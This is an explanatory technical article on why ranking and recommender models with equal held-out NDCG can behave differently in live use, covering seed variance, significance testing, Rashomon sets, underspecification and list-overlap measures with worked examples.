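# Ranking models with equal held-out NDCG and different live behaviour, and how to detect the difference

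## How ranking models are tuned, and what it means for two to have equal NDCG

A ranking model scores candidate items for a user or a search query and sorts them by score. Shops, travel sites, video services and search engines use such models to decide what people see and in what order. Training fits the model's parameters to records of past behaviour. Before training starts, engineers set other values called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each update), the embedding size (how many numbers describe each user and item), the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages the model from memorising its data), and the weights of the terms in the training loss. A configuration is one complete setting of these hyperparameters.

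Practitioners try many configurations because they can't tell in advance which will do best. They fit the parameters on a training set, compare configurations on a validation set, and score the winner on a test set that played no part in the choice. Some split the data randomly. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in Recommender Systems* gives a 70:30 split as its example and warns that the score depends on the particular random split. Others split by time, which is closer to what a deployed model faces. *TriGen* (Zou, Tie and colleagues, 2026) does this on a public dataset of Amazon reviews, using roughly the earliest 80% of each user's samples for training, the next 10% for validation and the latest 10% for testing. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (Sun, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the leave-one-out version, with each user's last item for testing and the second-to-last for validation.

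To tune a model, a search program picks a configuration, trains the model, computes its validation score and picks again. *Single-Branch Network Architectures to Close the Modality Gap in Multimodal Recommendation* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to select the configuration with the highest NDCG@10 on the validation set and evaluate only selected configurations on the test set. The number of configurations tried varies widely. *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection* (2025) allowed 20 hyperparameter combinations per algorithm and dataset, while *Pathwise Alignment for Collaborative Filtering* (2026) allowed 500 trials per method and dataset, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and embedding sizes from 64 to 512. Language models now run parts of the loop as well. In *Try Before You Evolve* (2026), an automated search edits the recommender itself and promotes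 or rejects each edit by NDCG@10 on a set of selection users.

At a company, the winning model still has to pass a live test. The standard one is the A/B test, in which the site randomly assigns each user to the current model or the new one and compares the two groups' behaviour. Two common live metrics are click-through rate, the share of displayed results that users click, and conversion, the share of sessions that end in a purchase. Live metrics can move in opposite directions. In *Retail Product Search*, Sonagara, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that one version of the retailer Target's search engine raised add-to-cart actions per visitor by 1.25% while order conversion fell by 1.20%.

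Testing 500 candidates live is impractical. Each of Target's live tests ran for four weeks. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, a 2023 study at Amazon, Wang, Gao and colleagues point out that every test uses a large amount of user feedback and that a poor model damages users' trust in the site. So teams first filter candidates by held-out NDCG, meaning NDCG on data kept out of training, and test only the remaining ones live.

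### The formula, and one list by hand

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the items in a list and counts each item for less the further down it stands. For the top $k$ positions,

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{g(y_j)}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

where $y_j$ is the relevance label of the item at position $j$. The gain $g$ is either the label itself or $2^{y}-1$, which favours high labels more strongly. The discount is 1 at the first position and 2 at the third, so an item in third place counts half as much as it would at the top. Queries differ in how many relevant items they have, and the raw sums are therefore hard to compare. Normalised DCG divides by the DCG of the best possible order of the same labels (the ideal DCG, or IDCG):

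$$\mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the figure a team quotes is usually the average over all held-out queries or users.

Suppose a model returns five products whose labels, from the top, are 3, 0, 2, 0 and 1, and that no other product has a label above zero. With the plain gain the sums are:

| Position | Discount | Label in the model's list | Contribution | Label in the ideal list | Contribution |
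|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3 | 3.000 | 3 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 1 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 4.387 | | 4.762 |

NDCG@5 is 4.387 / 4.762, or 0.921. With the gain $2^{y}-1$, the same list scores 0.946, so two NDCG figures are comparable only if they use the same gain, cutoff and labels.

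Under leave-one-out, each user has one relevant item, so the user's NDCG is $1/\log_2(1+r)$, where $r$ is the item's rank. This is 1 for first place, 0.631 for second, 0.289 for tenth, and 0 below the cutoff. On a test set of 6,040 users, moving the held-out item from second place to first for about 33 users raises NDCG@10 by 0.002.

### Where the labels come from

In most industrial work, the labels come from user behaviour. Sonagara and colleagues graded query–product pairs from 0 to 4 according to clicks, add-to-cart actions and purchases, for more than 5,000 queries with about 200 candidate products each. Wang and colleagues tried three labels: whether the user bought the product, how many units they bought, and an estimated probability of purchase. On a travel site, the label can be a booking.

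All such labels depend on what an earlier system showed. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) models a feed in which the log holds only items that the user scrolled to. Estimating a new model's live reward from such a log requires assuming that every item the new model would expose had some chance of exposure under the old one. Where that assumption fails, an item has no label because nobody saw it, and an evaluation that treats missing clicks as irrelevance gives it a zero even if users would have liked it.

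Popularity bias is the tendency of logs, metrics and models to favour what people already saw or chose often. One source of it is that items often collect more labels if the old system showed them frequently. The bias also appears in model output. Sun and colleagues trained a recommender on Amazon beauty products and pooled the top 100 recommendations of all users. The pool contained 88.7% of the items in the most popular quarter of the catalogue and 14.0% of those in the rarest quarter.

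### What "equal" can mean

In the weakest sense, two configurations are equal when their scores match to the number of digits reported. In a tuning table in *From Item Scores to Semantic Tokens* (2026), retrieval widths of 500 and 1,000 both give a validation NDCG@10 of 0.0316 on one dataset. Four decimals guarantee only that the gap is below 0.0001, or about 0.3% of the score. The paper uses the smallest width whose average score over four datasets is within 0.5% of the best, with a further limit on the loss in any single dataset. The Target team also had a near-tie when a change in how it sampled training data moved every offline metric by less than 0.001. It kept the change to balance coverage, which its test set did not measure directly.

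A stricter sense comes from a paired significance test. For each held-out query one takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models' NDCG, and compares the mean difference with its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of queries. Two models now count as "equal" when $t$ is too small to rule out chance. But the standard error shrinks with $\sqrt n$, so the result depends heavily on the size of the test set. In *Inference at Scale*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) fitted a simulation to the scores of 58 recommender configurations and 63 search systems, then generated comparisons in which they knew the true gap. With thousands of users or queries, most tests almost always reported a significant difference, even when the true gap was very small. The popular sign and Wilcoxon tests also produced too many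 false positives at that scale. They recommend judging the size of the gap alongside its p-value. At Amazon, with about two million queries, a gap of 0.00013 could be significant.

A small test set can miss a real difference between two models, so failing to find one is poor evidence that there is none. A non-inferiority test addresses this by fixing a margin in advance and checking whether the data rule out a loss larger than that margin. *MLPs are Efficient Distilled Generative Recommenders* (2026) set the margin at 1% of the baseline's NDCG@10 and showed that a faster model stayed within it over three training runs on each of three datasets.

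### Two runs of one configuration

Neither the printed digits nor the paired test over queries accounts for variation between training runs. A number called the seed determines the random initial parameter values and the random order in which the data is read. Training the same configuration with a different seed produces a model with a different score and often different recommendations.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the score moves. One of their models is a version of TIGER, a recommender that gives each item a short sequence of codes and predicts the next item by generating its codes one at a time. Another, CQG-Single, produces one vector and looks up the items nearest to it. They trained each model seven times on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, and tested every run on the same 6,040 users. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

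| Seed | TIGER | CQG-Single | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.1756 | 0.1736 | −0.0020 |
| 43 | 0.1751 | 0.1874 | +0.0123 |
| 44 | 0.1644 | 0.1831 | +0.0187 |
| 45 | 0.1768 | 0.1830 | +0.0062 |
| 46 | 0.1781 | 0.1849 | +0.0068 |
| 47 | 0.1728 | 0.1832 | +0.0104 |
| 48 | 0.1747 | 0.1804 | +0.0057 |
| Mean | 0.1739 | 0.1822 | +0.0083 |

A researcher who trained each model once, with seed 42, would have found TIGER ahead by 0.002. CQG-Single leads by much more in all six other rows.

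TIGER's seven runs all use the same configuration, and their scores range from 0.1644 to 0.1781, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The difference between two independent runs therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.0045$, or 0.0064, about three times the gap of 0.002. Of the 21 possible pairs of runs, 14 differ by more than 0.002. If a second configuration were truly better by 0.002 and equally variable, and the scores were roughly normal, comparing one run of each would put the two configurations in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

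Much of this spread comes from one bad run, seed 44. Without it, the standard deviation drops to 0.0018 and the 62% rises to 78%, which is still a weak basis for a choice. There is no good reason to exclude it, because a tuning loop that trains each configuration only once cannot identify a bad run.

TIGER is fairly noisy on this dataset, and other models vary less. The faster model in *MLPs are Efficient Distilled Generative Recommenders* had a standard deviation of only 0.0001 to 0.0002 over three seeds, on scores between 0.025 and 0.051, though all three runs learned from the same teacher model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reran a set of published recommenders with fixed seeds. Repeated runs of four of them agreed to within 0.0008 on every test metric. A fifth ranged from 0.1211 to 0.1275 on Recall@10 (the share of relevant items that reach the top ten), because some GPU operations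 do not give identical results each time. The spread depends on the model and dataset, so a team has to measure its own.

### Why more test queries do not cure it

A larger test set looks like the natural remedy, and it does remove one part of the noise. For one run each of configurations A and B, scored on the same $n$ queries, the variance of the observed gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}$$

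where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the true spreads between seeds and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences. Only the last term contains $n$. Take 0.004 for both seed spreads and 0.2 for $\sigma_d$, invented values but plausible ones for a case like TIGER's. With 6,040 users the gap has a standard deviation of 0.0062. With a hundred times as many users it is 0.0057. The paired test would by then call almost any gap significant, and correctly so, for those two trained models. It has nothing to do with whether configuration A would beat configuration B again after retraining.

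Measurements in neighbouring fields show the same split. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained one image generator with 25 seeds and scored each with ten sets of generated images. The spread between training seeds was 3.2 times the spread between image sets, and generating ten times as many images would reduce only the latter. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), on language models, estimated the noise due to the finite validation set and subtracted it from the observed variance between runs. In the case it examined, most of the uncertainty came from the seed. The same correction would lower TIGER's 0.0045 somewhat, since 6,040 users is not many. The OpenEuroLLM paper also found that the seed spread was up to three times larger at high learning rates or small batch sizes. Tuning varies both of these settings, so some configurations will be noisier than others.

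The tuning loop also inflates the winning score because it keeps the maximum. If 20 configurations were equally good and their scores had the same spread as TIGER's, the best of the 20 scores would on average be about 0.008 above their common mean by luck alone.

More training runs do help. For a gap of 0.002 to reach twice its standard error, each configuration needs about 40 seeds if the spread across seeds is 0.0045, and about seven if it is 0.0018. *Candidate-dependent residual routing trades top-of-list accuracy for recall in sequential recommendation* (2026) used five pairs of runs, which gave a 95% interval of about ±0.6% around the relative difference, or ±0.002 at its baseline NDCG@10 of 0.345. Few teams can run even five pairs for every candidate in a search of hundreds.

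In the sections that follow, configurations are tied if the difference in their held-out NDCG is too small to distinguish from the combined noise of queries and seeds. Where a study used one of the looser meanings, the text gives the gap it accepted. Any such tolerance is partly a convention. The five-seed study, for example, set its tolerance at about 0.00345 NDCG and describes it as "not a calibrated measure of business utility".

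## Mathematical reasons why one NDCG value leaves live behaviour open

Even with unlimited test users and no variation between training runs, two models could have the same NDCG and show users different lists. NDCG scores each user's list and averages the scores over users, and many different sets of lists have the same average. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (Diaz, 2022) criticises ranking metrics in general for collapsing differences between users into a single number and for relying on assumptions about user behaviour that may not hold on a given site.

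### How far down people look

In a hypothetical test with one relevant item per user and a cutoff of three, model A puts the item first for half the users and leaves it out of the top three for the rest. Model B puts it third for everyone. A's NDCG@3 is the average of 1 and 0, and B's is $1/\log_2 4$ for every user, so both score 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share who find the item if everyone looks only at the first position | 50% | 0% |
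| Share who find the item if everyone scans all three | 50% | 100% |

If a share $q$ of users scan all three items and the others stop after the first, A works for 50% of users regardless of $q$, and B works for a share $q$ of them. B is therefore the better model when more than half the users scan all three items.

Using NDCG's discount amounts to guessing how far down the list users look. The weights at the three positions are 1, 0.631 and 0.5, which match an audience where everyone looks at the first item, 63% get to the second and 50% get to the third. A and B are equal for that audience but not for most others.

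A team can measure browsing behaviour instead of guessing it. *Revisiting N2DCG* (2026) does this for carousels, the rows of items that scroll sideways on video sites. It uses eye-tracking data from people browsing freely to count how often they looked at each position, then fits the discount to those frequencies. Diaz replaces the single discount with several simulated groups of users for each query and compares the two lists for each group. This method told systems apart better than standard metrics did, but the result covers only offline comparisons.

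NDCG@$k$ also ignores everything below position $k$. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) prove in *Beyond Surrogates* that the sets of optimal models are nested, so every model that is optimal for a metric cut off at 20 is also optimal at 10, but a model that is optimal at 10 may not be optimal at 20. If a shop tunes on NDCG@10 and loads 40 results per page, the metric does not constrain the order of the last 30.

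### Slots without a label

Under leave-one-out testing, each user has one held-out item. Suppose two models both rank that item fourth in their top-ten lists, and the lists share no other items. Each list has an NDCG of $1/\log_2 5$, or about 0.431. The Jaccard similarity of the lists (the number of items in both divided by the number in either) is 1/19, or about 0.05.

With a catalogue of 1,000 items, there are about $10^{27}$ ways to fill the other nine places in order, all with the same NDCG. But live users respond to those nine items too. If they click each one with a probability of 1% in one list and 3% in the other, the nine items add an average of 0.09 clicks per visit in the first list and 0.27 in the second.

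NDCG can miss differences in live behaviour because it conventionally counts unlabelled items as irrelevant. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that, where recorded feedback is concentrated on popular items, this can favour models that recommend bestsellers over models that find good but less exposed items.

Complete labels would help only in part, because different rankings can still have the same NDCG. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how people are chosen for scarce places, such as jobs or healthcare programmes, and points out that there are over 3.2 million ways to pick 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. There are just as many ways to pick ten films for a viewer who would enjoy any of 25. With graded labels, two products with the same grade can swap places without changing NDCG, even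 if one costs $20 and the other $200.

Two models can lead to different pages even when they rank all the items in the same order. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes that NDCG is the same for all scoring functions that produce the same order. But many sites also use the scores for other purposes, such as combining relevance with price or hiding weak results, and these depend on the size of each score.

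### Averaging over users

Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another. Model C scores 0.50 for both groups. Model D scores 0.55 for the large group and 0.30 for the small one. The averages are equal:

$$0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.50=0.8\times0.55+0.2\times0.30=0.50$$

The large group has four times as many members, so a gain of 0.05 there offsets a loss of 0.20 in the small group. Live metrics often weight people differently. If the small group makes half of all visits, the average per visit is still 0.50 for C but only 0.425 for D. (Normalising DCG separately for each user distorts the weights again, and can reverse the order of two models.)

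Real recommenders serve some groups better than others. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) found that recommendation quality differed significantly by age and gender, and was better for users from countries with more people in the dataset. This is evidence of gaps within a model, but it doesn't show that models with equal NDCG have different gaps. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) argues that teams should report how benefit is distributed between and within groups. A table with one row per group would be enough to show the difference between C and D.

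### Items outside the candidate set

Some offline tests use the new model only to re-rank the results that the old system displayed, then score the new order. The offline test at Airbnb, a home-rental site, had this limitation. Suppose the log holds ten results per search, from a catalogue of 10,000 products. Models E and F put the ten in the same order, so they get the same NDCG. In live use, each model scores the whole catalogue. E ranks the ten logged products above everything else, while F ranks eight unlogged products above all of them. Their live top tens share only two products, a Jaccard similarity of 2/18, and collecting more logged data of this kind would not reveal the difference.

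To save computing time, researchers often rank the held-out item against a random sample of other items instead of the full catalogue, which causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model ranks the held-out item eleventh, behind ten of 10,000 other items. Its NDCG@10 on the full catalogue is 0. A random sample of 100 of the others has a 90% chance of containing none of those ten, in which case the held-out item ranks first. The model's average NDCG@10 on such samples is about 0.96, close to the 1.0 of a model that ranks the item first in the full catalogue.

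*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work on choosing the candidate set. Krichene and Rendle compared sampled tests with full ones and concluded that sampling biases the result. Cañamares and Castells found that neither the smallest nor the largest candidate set is always best, so ranking the full catalogue does not fully solve the problem.

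### From one metric to another

Pu and colleagues also work out how much a model can lose on one metric while it stays close to the best on another. They call the shortfall from the best achievable score regret, and define a transfer function from metric $A$ to metric $B$:

$$\Psi_{A\to B}(\varepsilon)=\sup_f\{\mathrm{Regret}_B(f):\mathrm{Regret}_A(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

This is the worst regret on $B$ among all models whose regret on $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

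Pu and colleagues' main example compares NDCG with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random relevant item above a random irrelevant one. If a list of 1,000 items has one relevant item and the model ranks it second instead of first, AUC falls by 1/999, or 0.001, while NDCG falls by 0.369. When relevant items are this rare, the largest possible ratio of a change in NDCG to the matching change in AUC grows in proportion to the length of the list. The largest ratio of AUC change to NDCG change grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length, which makes NDCG the safer metric to tune on. Pu and colleagues also trained a recommender on MovieLens-1M with two different losses. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.9212 and 0.9207, while the NDCG@10 scores were 0.2349 and 0.2434. They offer the theory as an explanation of why offline AUC gains vanish in production, but their experiments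 are a simulation and an offline test.

By the same reasoning, an NDCG score only loosely constrains simpler quantities, such as the share of users whose held-out item appears in the top ten. TIGER averaged an NDCG@10 of 0.174 over seven runs on MovieLens-1M. A model could get that score by ranking the held-out item first for about 17% of users, or tenth for about 60%, and leaving it out of the top ten for everyone else. The range is narrower near the top of the scale. An NDCG@10 of 0.95 requires the item to be in the top ten for at least 95% of users, but few recommenders score close to that.

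### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call the set of near-best models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which gives four conflicting accounts of a murder. Leo Breiman introduced the idea to modelling in 2001. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022), he trained a neural network 100 times from different random starts and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

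Researchers usually define the set with a loss. For NDCG, where higher is better, let $\mathcal F$ be the models under consideration, $N(f)$ the held-out NDCG of model $f$, and $N^\star$ the best score in $\mathcal F$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon\ge0$,

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F: N(f)\ge N^\star-\varepsilon\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap that the measurement can resolve, the Rashomon set contains the best model and every model tied with it. Nobody can list all its members for a neural network, but a tuning run finds some of them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the members that a given training procedure reaches.

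Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, add the other half of the definition. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they perform alike on the chosen metrics and differ by more than a threshold $\tau$ on something else that matters:

$$|N(f)-N(g)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\delta(f,g)>\tau$$

For a shop, $\delta$ could be one minus the Jaccard similarity of the lists, or the difference in average price or in orders per user. The choice of $\delta$ matters because a large Rashomon set is harmless if its members are nearly identical.

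Two standard measures of disagreement compare a set of models with a baseline model. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one model in the set gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if a single model from the set replaced the baseline. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) adapts ambiguity to selections of fixed size, which makes it the closest of these measures to a ranked list. The adapted measure counts how many of the baseline's top $k$ fall outside the top $k$ of at least one other model in the set.

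Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Suppose five tied models each replace two of the baseline's ten items, and no two models replace the same item. Top-ten ambiguity is then 100%, but discrepancy is only 20%, because switching from the baseline to any one of the models changes two items. Discrepancy is more useful to a team replacing one model with another, since ambiguity rises with the number of models trained.

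The early measurements come from yes-or-no predictions about people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found an ambiguity of 44% on a re-arrest dataset. On a violent-offence dataset, models within a 1% tolerance gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Disagreement between near-equal models can therefore affect one group much more than another, as in the example of models C and D.

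### Underspecification

A Rashomon set matters in practice if its members behave differently after release. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is common. It calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. If held-out performance is the only criterion, an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which of these models the team gets. The models may behave differently on new kinds of data, and the team can't predict this from the held-out score.

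They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, and about 5% with the second. The forecasts differ because the early data determine only $\beta-1/D$, while the size of the peak depends on $\beta D$.

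In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seeds. The test images were ordinary photographs from ImageNet, distorted versions of the same photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over the 50 models |
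|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.759 | 0.001 |
| Pixelated | 0.197 | 0.024 |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 | 0.003 |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 | 0.002 |

The low averages show that distortion hurts every copy. The evidence for underspecification is the spread between copies, which is about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If all the copies had learned the same wrong pattern from the training data, they would have failed to the same degree. Accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict which copies would do best on distorted ones.

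Even on undistorted ImageNet photographs, two copies with nearly identical accuracy gave different answers for 16% of images on average. This fell to 6.4% for a larger model with more pre-training, so the disagreement rate varies between neural networks.

The study covers images, medicine, language and genomics, but not recommenders or search engines. Its argument carries over fairly naturally, because releasing a ranking model changes its own data as users respond to items that the old system rarely or never showed them. However, the size of the effect in the ImageNet test depends heavily on the distortion, and the test doesn't show how large the effect of a release would be.

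D'Amour and colleagues conclude that teams need stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the held-out score does not determine. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) develops the idea for causal models and formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidates.

### How much of this freedom trained models use

The worked examples show what is possible, but worst cases can greatly overstate the likely difference between models. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for models that forecast a series several steps ahead. Membership of the Rashomon set limits only a model's total error, which could in principle all fall on a single prediction. With absolute error and 2,400 predictions, two members could therefore differ on one prediction by 4,800 times the permitted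 average error.

Trained models were far from such extremes. Albini and colleagues trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets and kept every model within 5% of the best validation error. At a typical step, the highest and lowest forecasts differed by 2.55, compared with an average error of 0.99 for the best models. Even so, for one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of 173 near-best models predicted a rise and 98 predicted a fall.

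There are also conditions under which independently trained models have to agree. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity for squared error. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the mean squared errors of two models, and $E_{\text{avg}}$ the error of a third model that averages their predictions. The expected squared difference between the first two models' predictions is then

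$$\Delta=2E_1+2E_2-4E_{\text{avg}}$$

If two models each have an error of 0.20 and the average of their predictions has an error of 0.19, the squared difference between their predictions is 0.04. If averaging doesn't reduce the error, the models make the same predictions. Eaton and colleagues use this to show that disagreement shrinks to zero for several common methods as the models grow. For example, when each model combines the predictions of $k$ separately trained models, two such combinations disagree by at most four times the reduction in error from doubling $k$. A team whose error has stopped falling as its models grow can expect retrained models to make similar predictions.

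Their result holds for squared error and other strongly convex losses, but similar scores don't guarantee similar lists. If one model gives two products scores of 0.501 and 0.500, and another gives them 0.500 and 0.501, the order flips although the models' scores for each product differ by only 0.001. Hsu and Calmon make the same point about classifiers, and warn that counting flipped decisions can exaggerate how much models disagree. In a ranking, the flip may not matter if the two products are equally good, but it may matter a good deal if only one of them fits on the screen.

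Models with equal NDCG may also behave alike because they were trained on the same data. In a case study of healthcare places, Jain and colleagues found that models sampled from the Rashomon set missed many of the equally good selections and tended to turn down the same people. One reason they give is that biased data can lead every near-best model to rate certain qualified people as risky. Recommenders trained on the same log may likewise share a popularity bias, and their lists would then differ less than the count of $10^{27}$ suggests.

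We can't work out from the mathematics alone how often ranking models with equal NDCG differ in practice, because that depends on the data, the type of model and the training method. Finding out requires training such models and comparing their lists. The mathematics also doesn't show whether users notice, since nine different items may please them just as well as the nine they replaced.

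## Offline experiments: how far recommendations change while accuracy stays the same

Researchers can check offline how differently two equally accurate models behave. They train both models on the same records, generate a list of recommendations from each for every test user, and compare the lists. Most published comparisons use public data on films, music, books or places and rely on four measures.

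### Measuring overlap and concentration

If two lists of $k$ items share $s$ of them, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J=\frac{s}{2k-s}$$

The values are lower than one might expect. Two top-ten lists with half their items in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

| Items shared by two top-ten lists | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

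Jaccard similarity takes no account of order, but rank-biased overlap (RBO) does. For every depth $d$, it takes the share $o_d$ of common items among the first $d$ items of each list. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor $p$, usually 0.9, at each step:

$$\mathrm{RBO@}k=\frac{o_1+p\,o_2+p^2o_3+\dots+p^{k-1}o_k}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

The lists (a, b, d) and (b, a, d) each share two items with (a, b, c), so each has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 with it. The RBO is 0.90 for (a, b, d) but 0.53 for (b, a, d), which has a different item at the top. The original RBO assumes infinitely long lists and divides by the sum of the weights at all depths, so two identical top-ten lists score only 0.65. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano et al., 2023) divides by the sum of the first $k$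 weights only, so identical lists score 1.

Coverage is the share of the catalogue that a model recommends to at least one user. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the model spreads its recommendations over the $n$ items of the catalogue. With the items sorted from least to most recommended, and $r_i$ as item $i$'s share of all recommendations,

$$G=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,r_i$$

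This is 0 if every item gets the same share and 1 if a single item gets everything. Suppose a shop has five products and recommends two of them to each of five users:

| Times each product is recommended | Coverage | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 40% | 0.75 |

A model can recommend most of a catalogue and still draw most of its recommendations from a small share of it. In *What recommenders recommend* (Jannach, Lerche and colleagues, 2015), one model recommended 865 of 963 films at least once, but about 70% of its recommendations came from 120 films.

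### The same configuration with a new seed

Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a vector and predicts a preference from the product of the two. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three such methods ten times each on five datasets. They changed only the starting vectors, and kept the data and the order in which training read it the same. They then compared the top-ten lists of the first run with those of the other nine. These are the average Jaccard similarities:

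| Dataset | BPR-MF | Funk-MF | P-MF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last.fm (music) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| CiteULike (papers) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A similarity of 0.78 means that two lists share nearly nine of their ten items, and 0.05 means that they share about one. Lists with a similarity of 0.5 still share about 6.7 items, so Gabbolini and colleagues overstate the instability when they treat any value below 0.5 as meaning that more than half of the recommendations changed. On BookCrossing, however, more than half did change with all three methods.

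Much of the difference between datasets comes from how much data each item has. The MovieLens data contains 2.5% of all possible user–film pairs, while the BookCrossing data contains 0.06% of all possible user–book pairs. Training adjusts a popular item's vector very often but a rare item's only a few times, so the rare item's vector stays close to its random starting point. Gabbolini and colleagues grouped items by popularity and found that popular items kept much the same neighbours from run to run, but rare items did not.

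They give no accuracy figure for the individual runs, so we can't tell which of the ten were tied. Betello and colleagues report both accuracy and overlap. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec, two recommenders that predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, using two random seeds for each. Two of their datasets contain film ratings, and two contain check-ins in New York and Tokyo from the app Foursquare. The last column gives the approximate number of shared items in the top 20, calculated from the average Jaccard similarity.

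| Model and dataset | Change in NDCG@20 | Jaccard similarity | Items shared, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-100K | 0.3% | 0.489 | 13 |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.5% | 0.569 | 15 |
| SASRec, New York | 0.3% | 0.273 | 9 |
| SASRec, Tokyo | 0.02% | 0.267 | 8 |
| GRU4Rec, MovieLens-100K | 0.1% | 0.413 | 12 |
| GRU4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 2.5% | 0.347 | 10 |
| GRU4Rec, New York | 0.1% | 0.083 | 3 |
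| GRU4Rec, Tokyo | 3.4% | 0.165 | 6 |

Six of the eight NDCG changes are 0.5% or less, and 23 of the 32 changes across all four accuracy metrics are below 1%. Yet GRU4Rec's two New York models, with almost the same NDCG, agreed on only about three places in 20. The Foursquare catalogues hold 38,333 and 61,858 places, while the film catalogues hold a few thousand titles at most, so the Foursquare models have many more candidates for each slot. The individual figures are rough because each row uses only one pair of seeds. Betello and colleagues also used default hyperparameters, so tuned models might agree more or less.

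Any comparison of configurations needs seed figures like these as a baseline. If two seeds of configuration A share 10 of 20 items, and A also shares 10 with configuration B, the overlap is no evidence that changing the hyperparameters had any effect.

### Small changes to the training data

Retraining on slightly different data can also change the lists, even with the seed fixed. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), Oh, Ustun and colleagues trained four sequential recommenders twice each, leaving out one randomly chosen interaction, such as a single check-in, the second time. Their measure, Rank List Sensitivity, is the average similarity between the lists before and after the change, so a high value means a stable model, despite the name.

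They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the held-out item. The largest change in their table was 0.0009, from 0.8250 to 0.8241. On the Foursquare data, the average RBO ranged from 0.78 for the least stable model to 0.93 for the most stable, LatentCross.

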